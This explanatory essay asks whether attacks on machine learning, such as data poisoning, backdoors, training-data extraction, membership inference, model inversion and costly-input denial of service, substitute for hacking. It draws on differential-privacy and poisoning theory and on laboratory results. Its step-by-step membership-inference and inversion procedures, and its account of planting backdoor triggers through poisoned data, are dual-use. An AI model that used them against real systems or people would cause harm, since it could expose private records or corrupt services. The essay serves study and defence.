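# Data poisoning, training-data extraction and denial of service as substitutes for hacking machine learning systems

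## What it means to steal from or stop a model without breaking in

Hacking usually means getting into a computer, account or file without permission. Machine learning systems can also be attacked through the way they learn, because their behaviour comes from patterns in example data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The field of adversarial machine learning studies these attacks. In its best-known demonstrations, stickers on a stop sign lead an image classifier to report a speed limit. Other attacks aim to take private data or put a system out of service, which hackers have long tried to do.

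*Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) argues that tricking a robot "can sometimes accomplish functionally the same ends as hacking it". Someone who wants private information could break into the system that holds it, or could reverse-engineer the training data, the examples from which the model learned. Someone who wants to shut a system down for a while could launch a denial-of-service attack, which makes the system unusable for its legitimate users, or could poison the training data until the system becomes useless "in one or more contexts". The essay is mostly about law, and it makes this claim in a single paragraph to support an argument about companies' incentives to secure their products.

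Calo and colleagues treat denial of service as conventional hacking that poisoning might replace, yet the usual denial-of-service attack doesn't require breaking in either. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines at once send a service more traffic than it can handle, through the same public address that customers use. The essay's idea of hacking is broad enough to include this, since its conclusion describes existing law as concerned with "breaking into or temporarily incapacitating a computer with code". Two years later, Calo drew the line more narrowly in a podcast interview, Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2020). He described the novelty as getting a system to misbehave "not by hacking into it, not by bypassing a security protocol", but a DDoS attack doesn't bypass a security protocol either.

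The choice of definition affects what would count as evidence. If querying a model yields the private data an intruder would have stolen, then getting it without breaking in is what makes extraction a substitute for hacking. But avoiding a break-in doesn't make poisoning better than a DDoS attack, because flooding a system with traffic doesn't require one either. Poisoning needs some other advantage, such as lower cost or longer-lasting damage.

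### How a model learns and answers

Training is the stage in which a program adjusts a model until its outputs are close to the desired ones. Inference is the later stage, in which the finished model processes new inputs. For instance, a bank might train a fraud detector on past records and then run it on new statements.

Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. A large model has many billions of them, and in deep learning they sit in successive layers. The training program measures how far the final output is from the target and repeatedly changes the weights in every layer to shrink the gap. The result is a file that anyone who holds it can copy. Calo and colleagues note that looking at the matrices of weights is trivial but knowing what they compute is not. A thief who copies the weights therefore does not yet have the training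 data and would still have to extract the records from the model, if it contains them at all.

Anthropic's own statements about whether models retain their training data are in tension. Its *Model training notice*, which describes how the company builds its Claude models, says that models "do not store text like a database" and do not draw on the original training data once training is over. The notice also says that removing repeated passages before training can make a model less likely to reproduce content it was trained on, which implies that models sometimes do reproduce it. Memorisation is an old problem in machine learning. A model can memorise the label of every training image, score almost perfectly on those images, and still be useless on any others. Developers call this overfitting and check for it by testing the model on examples held back from training.

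Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, process text as tokens, short chunks that are often only a few characters long. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. In post-training, human reviewers compare its answers, and the developer uses their ratings to adjust the model. At inference, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token takes computation. A short question that leads to a long answer can therefore be expensive for the operator, the organization that runs the system and is responsible for it.

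Most people who use a model have only query access, meaning they can send inputs and see the outputs but not the weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls an attack black-box when the attacker has query access and little or no other knowledge of the system. It calls an attack white-box when the attacker knows the whole system, including the training data and the model's architecture. It describes black-box attacks as the most practical because they use only the interfaces available to normal customers. Some services return only text, while others also return the probability the model gave to each token, which gives an attacker more information.

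### Where the training data comes from

In 2018 Calo and colleagues described collecting training data by downloading Google Images results for a category, asking online volunteers to label pictures, or observing which word a phone user types next. Today's largest models get their data through much the same channels. The European Union's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement of this duty began on 2 August 2026. *GPAI Training Transparency*, from the AIAL research lab at Trinity College Dublin, assessed 80 of these summaries and found problems of vagueness and incompleteness, although the summaries do list sources by type.

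OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than ten trillion tokens of training text. Some comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and some from pages that OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, collected. OpenAI may also use people's conversations with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, if their privacy settings allow it. Vendors and experienced professionals made other material to order, and OpenAI's earlier models generated synthetic data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists a similar mix, plus physical texts. Its user data includes chats that people submit with the thumbs and feedback buttons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also mentions crowd workers, whom the company engages through outside platforms to choose between answers and test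 the models' safety.

Phones contribute to training less directly. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) defines federated learning as a method in which devices train a model together without directly exchanging their local data. Each device uses its data to compute a change to the model, and a server combines the changes. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, was an early adopter, for features such as predicting the next word. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) describes a newer system that first collects uploads from phones, then trains on the server inside trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor. In a live test, an English-language model from this system matched the production model on key measures of usability. Both versions apply differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one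 record can change what a training procedure produces. Calo and colleagues had used a keyboard to illustrate the danger of extraction, since an attacker might recover from it a Social Security number or messages someone had typed into an encrypted app.

How much an attacker can steal by extracting training data depends on where the data came from. Extracting a private chat or typed message reveals more than extracting a page from the open web, which is already public. Public pages may still contain names and contact details, which Anthropic acknowledges collecting incidentally.

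Attackers can interfere with a model's training without entering the developer's computers. Anyone can publish a web page for a crawler to find, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that attackers may be able to buy web domains that a dataset links to and replace their content. A crowd worker can rate answers dishonestly, and the owner of a phone used to train a model can tamper with the update it sends to the server.

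### The routes to each goal

Security specialists sort attacks by the property they damage. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see information. Integrity means that data stay correct and a system works as intended. Availability means that users get timely and reliable access. Vassilev and colleagues keep this scheme but replace "confidentiality" with "privacy", following machine learning researchers, who use the word both for secrets about the model and for the exposure of training data.

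Stealing data breaches confidentiality, and stopping a system breaches availability. Poisoning is harder to classify. It breaches availability if the bad training data make a model poor at everything. But poisoning can also plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. The model still works normally for nearly everyone, and the NIST taxonomy counts the damage as a loss of integrity. The 2018 essay's phrase, useless "in one or more contexts", covers both kinds of damage, so a successful backdoor could fit the claim's wording without shutting anything down.

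Vassilev and colleagues treat attacks on the platforms that host models as a matter for traditional cybersecurity. The table below compares break-ins and traffic floods with machine learning attacks. The access requirements for the machine learning attacks follow their taxonomy.

| Goal | Route | What the attacker does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing data | Intrusion | Copies the training files or other stored records | Entry |
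| Stealing data | Training-data extraction | Recovers training records by questioning or analysing the trained model | Queries; some methods need the weights |
| Stealing data | Membership inference | Works out whether a particular record was in the training data | Queries; some methods need the weights |
| Stealing data | Poisoning, then questioning | Plants data that makes the model leak, then draws the leak out | Ability to contribute data, plus queries |
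| Stopping a system | Intrusion | Deletes or encrypts files, or switches the service off | Entry |
| Stopping a system | DDoS | Floods the service from many machines | Network traffic |
| Stopping a system | Costly inputs | Sends inputs of ordinary size that cause far more computation than usual | Queries |
| Stopping a system | Data poisoning | Adds or alters training data so that the model fails generally | Ability to contribute data |
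| Stopping a system for some inputs | Backdoor | Plants a trigger in training, then presents it in use | Ability to contribute data and to influence inputs |

Some of these attacks substitute for hacking only in certain circumstances. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and analyse them. If the developer keeps them secret, an attacker whose extraction method needs the weights will usually have to steal them first. Likewise, someone who breaks into a data store to alter its contents has committed an intrusion. Poisoning substitutes for hacking only when the attacker can supply the bad data through a channel that was already open to them.

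Training-data extraction also differs from the theft of documents that a chatbot looks up while it answers. Many chatbots can consult a company's documents this way, and an attacker may prompt one into revealing them. The two thefts look much alike from outside, but these documents were never in the training data, and the model need not have memorised anything.

### Five questions for judging a substitute

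A machine learning attack and its conventional counterpart can achieve the same kind of goal and still have little else in common, just as a broken window and a strike can both close a shop. Five questions help compare them more exactly.

1. Does it give the same result? An intruder who copies a database has every record in it, complete and labelled. Someone who questions a model gets only what the model reproduces, possibly mixed with invented text that looks just as convincing. Membership inference yields a yes or a no about a record the attacker must already have in hand. On the other side of the ledger, a flooded service gives no answers, while a poisoned one may go on giving bad ones.

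2. What access does it need? A public chatbot grants queries to anyone with an account. A bank's internal fraud model may grant them to nobody outside the bank.

3. What does it cost? The price may be money, a number of queries or a share of the training data. For costly inputs the useful figure is the amplification factor: the computation or delay that such an input causes, divided by that of an ordinary one. If a service has the computing capacity for 1,000 ordinary requests a second, inputs with an amplification factor of 50 would use it all up at 1,000 ÷ 50, or 20 a second.

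4. How sure is the attacker of success? An intruder can look at the files and see. A poisoner has to act before training and hope that the developer collects the bad data and fails to filter them out. The wait can be long. OpenAI dates GPTBot's crawling for GPT-6 Astra up to about May 2026 and the model's European release to 3 September, so that even a page the crawler caught near the end could have had no effect on the public through that model for three months or more.

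5. How long does the effect last? A flood ends when the traffic does. A poisoned model stays poisoned until the operator repairs it or goes back to an earlier version, and the thorough repair is expensive: according to Vassilev and colleagues, removing a record's influence exactly means retraining from scratch or from a saved checkpoint. A stolen record stays stolen, by whichever route it left.

### Two assumptions from 2018

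Calo and colleagues wrote in March 2018, and their account of the technology rests on two assumptions that bear directly on the claim.

The essay says that to attack the privacy of training data, an adversary "needs to obtain the full model", meaning its internal structure and its weights. Taken strictly, this undercuts half of the essay's comparison, because most commercial developers keep the weights of their best models secret, and an attacker who needs them would have to break in. But the essay is inconsistent about this. In one of its hypothetical cases, an employee reconstructs patients' data from a drug-dosing model just by querying it.

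The other assumption is that the techniques would work in the real world, which Calo and colleagues accepted for the sake of argument in their legal analysis. They cautioned that most applications of adversarial machine learning were "limited to academic proofs of concept" and did not necessarily reflect weaknesses in systems then in use. The most powerful attacks required white-box knowledge, which an outsider might not have of a proprietary model. Still, Calo and colleagues expected attackers to improve, and thought the threat at least as great as the one malicious programs had posed to early operating systems. Since then, researchers have tried to extract data from models whose weights they did not hold, and investigators have recorded attacks outside the laboratory, so both assumptions can now be tested.

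## What mathematics says an attacker can and cannot do

A proof can cover every attacker, including those using methods nobody has thought of yet, provided the real system meets the proof's assumptions. An experiment shows only what one attacker achieved against one model. Theorists have proved limits of this kind for stealing training records and for poisoning, while analyzing denial of service takes little more than arithmetic.

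### How differential privacy limits theft

Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients' records, and an attacker wants to know whether Alice's record was among them. Imagine two versions of the training data, identical except that one includes Alice. Training involves random choices, so each version could produce many different models, some likelier than others. Differential privacy requires the two sets of likelihoods to be close. In the standard definition, which Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) give in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, a training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of datasets S and S′ that differ in one record, and every set E of possible outcomes,

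Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ.

The number ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. The number δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, which developers often set below one divided by the number of records.

The limit on membership inference follows in one step. Whatever the attacker's method, some models will lead to the verdict "Alice was in" and the rest to "Alice was out". Let E be the set of models that lead to "in". If Alice's record was in the data, the probability of E is the true positive rate, the share of real members the attacker identifies. If it wasn't, the probability of E is the false positive rate, the share of outsiders the attacker wrongly names. The definition then becomes

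true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ,

a bound that *That which we call private* (2019) applies to any test for membership. Someone who guesses without looking at the model gets equal rates, so e^ε is roughly the most by which the model can improve on blind guessing.

The same reasoning gives a limit on extraction. If Alice's record contains a random nine-digit number, an attacker with one guess has a one-in-a-billion chance of getting it from a model trained without her record. Training on the record can raise that chance to at most e^ε times that, plus δ, which the table leaves out.

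| ε | e^ε | Most members an attacker can identify at a 0.1% false positive rate | Best chance of guessing the nine-digit number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 3 in a billion |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% | 7 in a billion |
| 8 | 2,981 | No useful limit | 3 in a million |

At ε = 1, an attacker who wrongly names one outsider in 1,000 can correctly name fewer than three members in 1,000. At ε = 8 the formula gives 298%, which rules nothing out. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) calls the membership limit "nearly vacuous" at that setting but adds that the training still gives some protection. The last column of the table shows one reason, since a long random secret remains hard to guess. (A δ of one in 100,000 would raise the chance to about 13 in a million.)

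Another reason is that a training run usually satisfies many (ε, δ) pairs at once, and a developer who reports only one leaves out the information in the others. Gomez and colleagues reanalysed an image classifier with ε = 8. At a false positive rate of 10%, the upper limit on the share of members an attacker could identify is 99.95% based on the single pair, but 61% based on a full accounting of the same run. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the full accounting gives a limit of about 6%.

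Developers usually obtain the guarantee through differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. In ordinary training, each example in a batch pushes the model's weights in some direction, and the weights move by the combined push. DP-SGD shortens any push above a set length, so that no single record can have much effect, and then adds random noise to hide the remaining effect. The noise also makes the model worse. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that a one-billion-parameter language model Google trained this way from the start performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

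Poisoning the other records doesn't weaken the guarantee of differential privacy, because the definition covers every pair of datasets that differ in one record, including pairs in which an attacker wrote every record except that one. Without the guarantee, even people with unremarkable records can't assume they are safe. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that a few poisoned examples can turn an ordinary record into an outlier, the kind of record that privacy attacks expose most easily.

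Repetition weakens the guarantee. When δ is zero, a secret that appears in k records is protected only at kε. VaultGemma's ε is at most 2, with a δ of about one in nine billion, and the protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counting as a separate unit. For seven copies, the multiplier could reach e^14, or about 1.2 million. In the post announcing the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that it essentially does not learn a fact that appears in a single sequence, but can generally supply one that appears in many. They recommend protecting each user's data as a unit where developers can tell whose data is whose.

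Google's test of VaultGemma, on about a million samples of training text, detected no memorisation. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, instead tested 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. Given the first 50 tokens of a passage, VaultGemma reproduced the next 50 exactly in 7.6% of cases. A larger Gemma model that Google trained without differential privacy did so in 10.9%. The two results are compatible because the privacy guarantee does not cover all the copies of a passage as a group.

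Differential privacy also limits only what the output of training reveals. An intruder who copies the hospital's files gets Alice's record whatever the value of ε. A strong guarantee can therefore prevent extraction and leave a break-in as the only way to steal her record.

### Why accurate models memorise rare cases

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved that training a model not to memorise, as developers might do to prevent data theft, can reduce accuracy even for the best possible learner. His argument concerns data with a long tail, meaning a few common types of example and many rare ones. Photographs of birds, for instance, cover many species from many angles, and some combinations appear in a training set only once.

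A training set of n photographs may contain only one picture of some unusual bird. Memorising its label will help the model label future photographs correctly if that type of bird makes up about one in n of them, but gains almost nothing if the type hardly ever recurs. One picture is not enough to tell these cases apart, so a learning algorithm has to memorise useless rare examples to benefit from the useful ones.

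Feldman measures memorisation by how much more likely a model is to label an example correctly when that example is in its training data than when it is left out. A large difference means the model memorised the label. He considers a case with 50,000 types of example and 50,000 training examples, in which the i-th most common type has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples are then the only one of their type. With ten equally common labels, the best achievable error rate is about 15%, and a learner that failed to fit those examples would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

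Differential privacy rules out this kind of memorisation when ε is small. If a model trained without a picture would choose the correct label from ten options 10% of the time, then at ε = 1 adding the picture can raise that to at most 27%, plus δ. Differential privacy also reduces accuracy, and the loss can be greater for less common groups, whose members supply many of the rare examples.

Feldman's theorem is about labels, however. A classifier can memorise that one photograph shows a kingfisher without being able to reproduce the photograph, so the theorem supports membership inference more than extraction. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites supporting experiments on images and language but says it is unclear how closely such theoretical settings resemble typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization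 Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorisation also helps models combine rare features.

### How much damage poisoning can force

*Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li, 1993) analyzes a poisoner who knows the right answers, can see the learner's internal state and has unlimited computing power. Each time the learner asks for an example, the poisoner supplies it with probability η (eta). The paper proves that, for almost any learning task, no learner can guarantee an error rate below η/(1 − η), regardless of how much data or computing power it has. This limit is 1.01% when 1% of the examples are malicious and 11.1% when 10% are.

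The proof constructs two cases that produce identical training data. Suppose a spam filter handles mail from two small senders, A and B, one of whom sends only spam and the other only genuine mail. If A is the spammer and accounts for one-ninth of the real spam, an adversary who controls 10% of the spam examples can fill them with messages from B. The spam examples are then 80% obvious spam, 10% messages from A and 10% messages from B. If B were the spammer, the adversary could insert A's messages instead and produce the same mix. The same method works on the genuine examples. The training data therefore doesn't show which sender is the spammer, and a filter that picks the wrong one misclassifies one-ninth of the spam and one-ninth of the genuine mail.

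This is a lower bound on the worst-case damage, and ordinary learners can do much worse. For the simple kinds of rule they studied, Kearns and Li showed that a learner could keep its error to little more than 4η by finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples, but the search might take impossibly long. Learners with less information are more fragile. If a learner sees only positive examples and must work out which of 101 yes-or-no features an item needs, it can guarantee an error below 10% only if less than 0.1% of the examples are malicious. Neural networks have no comparable guarantee, so experiments are needed to find out how badly they fail.

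An attacker who wants to put a system out of service would need to control a third of the training examples to force every possible learner to an error rate of 50%, no better than tossing a coin. An attacker who controls fewer has to exploit the weaknesses of a particular learner or choose a narrower target.

It also matters which examples the attacker can change. In Kearns and Li's model, these are selected at random. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare this with a model in which the adversary picks the examples to corrupt. They find that how the two models compare depends greatly on whether the learner must cope with any distribution of data or only a fixed one. Someone who adds pages to the web and hopes a crawler finds them has less choice than someone who can overwrite selected records.

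None of this limits backdoors, because Kearns and Li measure error on the clean distribution of examples, where an attacker's trigger would almost never occur. A model could fail on every input that contains the trigger and still have a measured error near zero.

### Outvoting the poison

A developer can also guarantee that a limited amount of poison won't change individual answers. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into groups, trains a separate model on each and lets the models vote. A fixed rule assigns each record to a group using only that record's contents, so an added bad record can't move the others and can corrupt only one model.

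Suppose eight of eleven models classify a message as genuine and three classify it as spam. Two poisoned records can change at most two votes, so "genuine" would still win 6 to 5. A third could reverse the result. In general, the answer cannot change if the number of records added or deleted is at most half the winning margin, with a small adjustment for ties. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, because the altered version may go into a different group.

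The drawback is that each model learns from less data. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, Levine and Feizi used 50 models. The vote was right on 70% of test images, and for half of all test images it was both right and provably safe against nine added photographs, or 0.018% of the training set. With 1,000 models, accuracy fell to 45%. Handwritten digits are much easier to learn from a few examples, so 3,000 models with about 20 images each reached 93% accuracy and could withstand 509 added images on half the test set.

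Better methods may not improve on this by much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to get an answer right, then no defence using N examples can tolerate many more than about N/n poisoned ones. If so, voting is already within a constant factor of the limit. Handwritten digits can be learned from few examples, which fits the large gap between digits and photographs.

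Voting also works against backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, provided the trigger doesn't affect a model trained on clean data. Each poisoned record still spoils only one vote on an input containing the trigger. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) instead derives guarantees from differential privacy, including guarantees against attackers who change both training data and later inputs. It tests them on the same two image datasets.

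Differential privacy can limit poisoning because it restricts the influence of every record, including malicious ones. This protection weakens as the number of malicious records grows, just as it does when a secret is repeated. In a test reported in *Amulet* (2025), private training cut a poisoning attack's success rate by 95 percentage points when there were 67 poisoned records, but made no difference when there were 3,367.

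### When costly inputs overwhelm a server

Suppose a share f of the requests to a service are costly inputs with amplification factor a. Each of them causes a units of work, and each of the other requests, a share of 1 − f, causes one. The average load per request is then

(1 − f) + fa = 1 + f(a − 1).

If 2% of requests have an amplification factor of 46, the load is 1 + 0.02 × 45, or 1.9 times the normal level. An attacker using ordinary requests would have to increase total traffic by 90% to add as much work.

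Whether this stops the service depends on its spare capacity. If work arrives faster than the servers can complete it, the backlog grows for as long as the attack lasts. At 1.9 times the normal load, a service that normally uses 50% of its capacity would run at 95% and keep running, with longer waits. One that normally uses 60% would need 114%. Each second of the attack would add 0.14 seconds' worth of work to the queue, so a new request would wait 8.4 seconds after one minute and 84 seconds after ten. Once the attack stopped, the 40% of capacity that normal traffic leaves spare would clear the backlog from a one-minute attack in 21 seconds.

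A server running a language model can run out of memory before it runs out of processing power. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference* (Nie, Si and Zhou, 2026) models a server that stores working data for each token of a request until the answer is complete. A longer answer takes up more memory and holds it for longer, so its total memory use over time grows roughly with the square of its length. By the paper's formula, an attacker who lengthens the answer to a 100-token question from 100 tokens to 1,000 could increase the request's total memory use over time by a factor of about 40.

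Nie and colleagues proved that once requests arrive faster than this memory limit allows, the backlog grows indefinitely, regardless of the order in which the server handles them. Slightly below the limit, a server that takes on new work whenever it has room stays stable. Their predictions were typically within 10% of what they measured on real processors. Scheduling can therefore change which requests wait, but an overloaded operator has to add machines, shorten answers or turn requests away.

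### Proofs and the systems they describe

A privacy proof applies to a real model only if the operator's program does what the proof describes. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, found a widespread mismatch. The usual analysis treats the output of each training step as a noisy sum of the examples' contributions to the weight update. Many programs then divide that sum by the batch size or its expected value, and either number can depend on whether a particular record is present. One extra record can therefore slightly change the scale of the noise across all the weights, and the change becomes easier to detect as the number of weights grows.

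Wang and colleagues audited implementations of four published methods, three of them built on Opacus, Meta's open-source library for private training. All four leaked more than the standard guarantee allows. The audits covered single training steps on small datasets, so they don't show how much a full-sized model would leak.

This kind of gap also matters when an attack seems to break a proven guarantee. Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) report in *Loss Landscape Poisoning* that they recovered secrets from models trained with DP-SGD by measuring how well the model predicts each candidate and its near neighbours. Differential privacy covers any calculation on the finished model, including this one. If the attack exceeds the limit set by ε and δ, either the secret was spread over several records or the training didn't deliver the stated guarantee. If it stays within the limit, the guarantee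 was too loose to protect the secret.

A proof that a defence stops a powerful attacker also covers weaker ones, but a proof that a powerful attacker can succeed may not apply to weaker ones. A defence that holds against someone who knows every training record except the target also holds against a stranger with a chatbot account. But Kearns and Li's theorem assumes a poisoner who sees the learner's internal state and knows all the right answers, so it does not show that someone who can only publish web pages could do the same damage.

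## Laboratory experiments on recovering training data

Most developers train their models without differential privacy, so there is no proven limit on what an attacker could learn from those models. Researchers have tested what can be learned by attacking them, mostly with membership inference, model inversion and verbatim extraction. In model inversion, the attacker infers a missing fact about a person from a model that uses such facts to make predictions. In verbatim extraction, the attacker gets a language model to reproduce passages of its training text.

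### Membership inference

Learning that a record was in a training set can be harmful in itself. If a hospital trained a model only on the records of patients with a certain disease, anyone who can show that Alice's record was among them has learned her diagnosis.

Attackers usually infer whether a record was in the training data from the model's loss, the gap between its output and the correct answer, which training tends to shrink more for the training examples than for new ones. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) built an attack for models that they could only query. They first trained "shadow models" to imitate the target, using similar data. Because they had picked this data themselves, they knew which records each shadow model had trained on. They then trained a separate attack model to tell, from a shadow model's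 output (a list of probabilities for the possible labels), records it had trained on from those it had not. Finally, they queried the target and passed its output to the attack model.

Shokri and colleagues used Google's and Amazon's machine learning services to train target models on 10,000 shopping records. Their attack had a median accuracy of 94% against the Google models and 74% against the Amazon models, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its accuracy was above 70% on Texas hospital discharge records.

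Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, objected to judging attacks by average accuracy. An attack that is always right about one person in 1,000 and guesses about the rest has almost the same average accuracy as one that is barely better than guessing about everyone, but only the first really exposes anyone. They tested a model trained on half of CIFAR-10 with an attack that classified images with low loss as training data. The attack was right 60% of the time, but only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss were in the training data, because an easy image has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it.

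Their likelihood-ratio attack therefore measures how hard each record is:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models on random halves of a dataset, so that half of them include the record in question.
2. Each shadow model gives some probability p to the record's correct label. The attacker converts p to log(p/(1 − p)), because these values roughly follow a bell curve, and fits one curve to the models that trained on the record and another to those that didn't.
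3. The attacker queries the target model and converts its probability in the same way.
4. The attacker divides the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second. If the ratio is above a chosen threshold, the attacker calls the record a member.

Suppose the two curves are centred on 5 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. A target that gives the correct label a probability of 99% scores 4.6. The first curve is about 27 times as high as the second at that point, which is strong evidence of membership.

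With 256 shadow models, the attack found 8.4% of the CIFAR-10 members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Shokri's method found 0.3% when Carlini and colleagues re-ran it on the same task. The new attack found 27.6% of members on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of image, but only 1.4% of the sentences in a small language model's training data. Each image model took six minutes to train, so an attacker could train all 256 one after another in about 26 hours.

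### False alarms

Even a very low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if members are rare. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 is a member and that an attack finds 10% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A million candidates include 1,000 members, and the attack finds 100 of them. It also wrongly names 999 of the 999,000 outsiders. Only 100 of its 1,099 accusations are right, or about 9%. In general, if a share π of the candidates are members,

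share of accusations that are right = (π × true positive rate) / (π × true positive rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate).

Researchers often test attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members. Under those conditions the same attack would be right 99% of the time.

A stricter threshold makes the attack's positive results more reliable. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, the likelihood-ratio attack still found 2.2% of the CIFAR-10 members. If one candidate in 1,000 were a member, 69% of the candidates it flagged would be members. But Carlini and colleagues set the threshold using the target's scores on known members and non-members, and a real attacker doesn't know which candidates are members.

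In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) set the threshold from the shadow models alone and trained the target with standard precautions against overfitting, such as randomly altering the training images. They aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001% on CIFAR-10, but the actual rate averaged 0.033% and varied widely between targets. When members made up 1% of candidates, 67% of accusations were right on average. Repeating the experiment with different random choices produced quite different lists of supposed members, so an attacker couldn't trust a single run to identify the most exposed people.

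### Membership in a language model's training data

Language models are harder to test because researchers seldom have a fair set of non-members. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. A simple classifier separated the two sets by detecting changes in what people write about. It used only the words in each article, without the language model, and found 94.7% of the members at a false positive rate of 5%.

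Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, avoided this problem by using models saved partway through training. Because the developers had shuffled the training data, the texts a model had already processed were of the same sort as those it had not yet processed. On this fairer test, six published attacks that don't use reference models (also called shadow models) did no better than chance against Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

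Attacks with reference models do better but require much more computation. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and used 128 reference models in most attacks. They scored the attacks by AUC, the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC stayed below 0.7 when the models saw each text once and had the usual amount of data for their size. An outsider copying this attack on a commercial model would have to train 128 models of roughly the same size as that model.

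Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated part of a real developer's training run. The Allen Institute for AI has published its model OLMo 2 1B along with the training data and the order in which the model processed them. Banaei and colleagues reran the last 50 billion tokens of the model's initial training with 7,814 documents added. They chose each added document at random from a pair of similar documents. As the reference, they used the institute's original model, which was not trained on the added documents.

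No real attacker would have such a good reference. Even so, the standard attack found only 3.8% of the documents the model had been trained on once, at a false positive rate of 1%. If one candidate document in 500 had been in the training data, fewer than 1% of the documents the attack flagged would have been in it. With a separate threshold for each kind of text, the attack found 52% of posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, but only 5.5% of scientific papers.

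A whole collection is much easier to detect than a single document. In about 80% of trials, comparing 13 inserted documents with their matched partners was enough to show that training had included the inserted set. A publisher trying to prove that a developer used its catalogue therefore has an easier task than a thief who wants to know about one patient. But the comparison documents have to be similar. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers from outside the training data with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly classified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time, because training on other papers had made all papers more predictable to the model.

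### Model inversion

Calo and colleagues' hypothetical case, in which an employee reconstructs patients' data by querying a drug-dosing model, closely resembles a real experiment. The experiment involved warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots and whose right dose depends partly on a patient's genes. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) took a published method for predicting the dose from a patient's genes, age, height and other details, and used it to predict the genes from the dose.

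Their attacker can query the model and knows a patient's actual dose and some of the patient's details. The attacker also has summary statistics of the kind that medical studies commonly publish, showing how common each attribute is and how accurate the model is. The attack then has four steps:

1. List every possible patient who matches the known details, including every possible version of the unknown gene.
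2. Run the model on each one to get a predicted dose.
3. Give each possible patient a weight, which is higher if the attributes are common and if the predicted dose fits the real one.
4. Add up the weights for each version of the gene and choose the version with the highest total.

For instance, if the model recommends 35 mg a week for someone of the patient's age and build with one version of a gene, and 20 mg for someone with another, then a patient taking 20 mg probably has the second version.

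Fredrikson and colleagues trained dosing models on 2,644 patients from an international dataset and kept 853 others for testing. For a gene called VKORC1, which has three possible combinations of variants, model inversion predicted a patient's combination correctly up to 58% of the time. Guessing from the overall frequencies was correct 36% of the time. A model trained specifically to predict the combination did only about 5 percentage points better than the inversion attack.

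Whether this counts as stealing training data depends on how well the attack works on people who weren't in the data. Fredrikson and colleagues found the attack about 4 percentage points more accurate for patients in the training set than for other patients, and took this as a sign that the model leaked information about them specifically. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) puts the difference at 3% and calls it negligible. It argues that a model can't leak a record it never used, so the right baseline is the attack's success on people outside the training set. Shokri and colleagues make the related point that a gene's effect on dose is a fact about the whole population, so a useful dosing model will let people infer the gene from the dose whether or not the patient was in the training set.

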